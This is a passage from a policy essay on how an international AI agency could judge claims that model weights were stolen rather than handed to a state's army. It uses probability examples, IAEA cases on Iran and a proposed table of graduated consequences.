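But a skilled insider could produce both clues in a real theft. A system administrator who erases part of the log and walks out with the weights on a memory card leaves a gap and no outside record. Counting cases shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 claims, 200 are staged thefts, and 60% × 75% of those, or 90, have both clues. The other 800 are real thefts, and if the clues were independent, 20% × 15% of those, or 24, would have both. Staged thefts would then make up 90 of the 114 claims with both clues, the same 79%.

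Now suppose that skilled insiders committed 80 of the 800 real thefts and left both clues every time. The overall rates of 20% and 15% stay the same, but now about 84 real thefts have both clues instead of 24. The probability of staging becomes

90 ÷ (90 + 84) ≈ 52%

Once inspectors know about the gap in the log, the missing outside record has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 instead of 5. The ratio rises to 1.9 if every staged theft with a gap in the log also lacks an outside record. A ratio of 1.9 would put the probability of staging at 59%.

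The starting odds matter as much as the clues. Nobody has found a case of a state staging a nuclear theft, so starting odds of one in five may be far too high. If only one claim in twenty is staged, the two clues raise the probability of staging to 44%, even when they are independent. An agency should publish its starting odds and its reasons for treating clues as independent, so that the accused government can dispute them.

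### What should follow when doubt remains

In many cases, inspectors will end up with a probability between 20% and 80% that the theft was staged. A treaty could require the agency to prove staging before the government faces any consequences. This protects real victims, but it also rewards a government that staged a theft for destroying logs and silencing witnesses, because its army keeps any copy of the weights it has unless the agency can prove the case.

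The treaty could instead require the state to reassure the agency, as paragraph 19 of the model nuclear agreement does. Iran's case shows how this works when a state blames somebody else. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, including one called Turquzabad. In November 2022 the IAEA's Board demanded "technically credible explanations" and the current location of the material (IAEA 2024). In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that sabotage was the most probable cause of the particles at Turquzabad and that supporting documents could follow "in due course".

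Sabotage could explain the particles, but it explains less well why satellite images showed containers moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018. Iran said this was normal at a scrap store. The Board didn't have to identify a saboteur or rule one out to find that Iran had "retained unknown nuclear material and/or heavily contaminated equipment" there, as quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The whereabouts of that material or equipment remain unknown.

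Applied to weights, this rule could require a government to prove that its army doesn't have a copy of a file, which no government can do. A fair version would instead base the judgment on the steps the government takes, such as preserving logs, making staff available and admitting inspectors.

A third approach attaches some consequences to every loss, whatever the cause. A company that has lost its weights has shown that its controls failed, and this is true whether a thief or a ministry got past them. The agency can therefore require better controls without deciding who did it. A treaty could combine the three approaches as follows, again as a worked design:

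| What the agency has established | What follows |
|---|---|
| A loss of declared weights, from any cause | For two years, agency equipment on the company's storage and exits, fewer copies and a security upgrade |
| A specific sign that the army has a copy | Interviews and a sealed comparison at the site concerned |
| Refusal of a required step | A breach in itself, whatever happened to the weights |
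| Strong evidence of staging from at least two unrelated kinds of source | A finding of breach, with penalties |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists similar steps for ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification to focused investigations and more intrusive checks. The list also includes switching off some of a state's computing clusters and imposing part of a penalty. Switching off declared clusters would do little about sixteen hidden chips. A partial penalty is harder to justify after a single loss, because it punishes a victim for bad luck.

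The survey's reason for partial penalties is that they deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. That reason applies better to repeated losses. If an honest state has a 5% chance of an unexplained loss each year, it will have three or more losses in about one of every 860 five-year periods. Even then, one group of thieves may have exploited the same weakness three times, so the agency should check for that before it draws conclusions.

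### Would this punish victims?

The obvious objection is that a robbed government gets two years of closer inspection for telling the truth, and will therefore keep quiet next time. The objection is partly right. In the earlier calculation, a state that would suffer 4 units of harm from reporting and get help worth 2 needed to face a penalty above 5 for hiding a theft, given a 40% chance of discovery. If closer inspection adds 3 units of harm, the penalty has to exceed

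(4 + 3 − 2) ÷ 0.4 = 12.5

The agency can recover some of this by paying for the new equipment and sending engineers to install it. If that makes its help worth 4 units instead of 2, the threshold falls to 7.5. It could also halve the inspection period for a government that reports on time, and apply a longer one to any loss that others discover first. Much of what the agency would require is also in a robbed company's own interest.

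The loss of a model's weights should never automatically give inspectors entry to military sites. Otherwise a rival could steal a company's weights to send inspectors into its country's military bases. The design therefore requires a specific sign that the army has a copy. A rival could fabricate that too, so the agency should ask where the file came from and who has had it since, and look for confirmation from a source that the accuser doesn't control.

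A false finding would do lasting damage. If the agency had condemned every government whose case had both clues in the example, 84 of the 174 condemned would have been victims. Some of those victims might leave the treaty, and others would learn not to report thefts. Penalties should therefore require more than a probability slightly above one half, and preferably at least one fact that is hard to explain if the theft was real, such as an army model descended from a version that didn't exist at the time of the alleged theft.

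It also helps to separate the people who establish facts from those who decide on penalties. The OPCW team could say who probably dropped the cylinders at Douma, but it had no power to declare Syria in breach of the convention. An AI agency's investigators could likewise publish their evidence, give the accused government time to answer, and leave the decision to the member states. Those states may vote for political reasons, but they would have the evidence when they voted.

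If nothing more turns up after two years, the extra inspections should end, but the agency shouldn't record the theft as confirmed. Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA described its questions about two Iranian sites as "no longer outstanding" but insisted this didn't mean "resolved". If the agency made the same distinction here, a government that had been robbed could return to normal inspections, while one that had staged the theft couldn't cite an official finding in its defense if its army's model appeared five years later.
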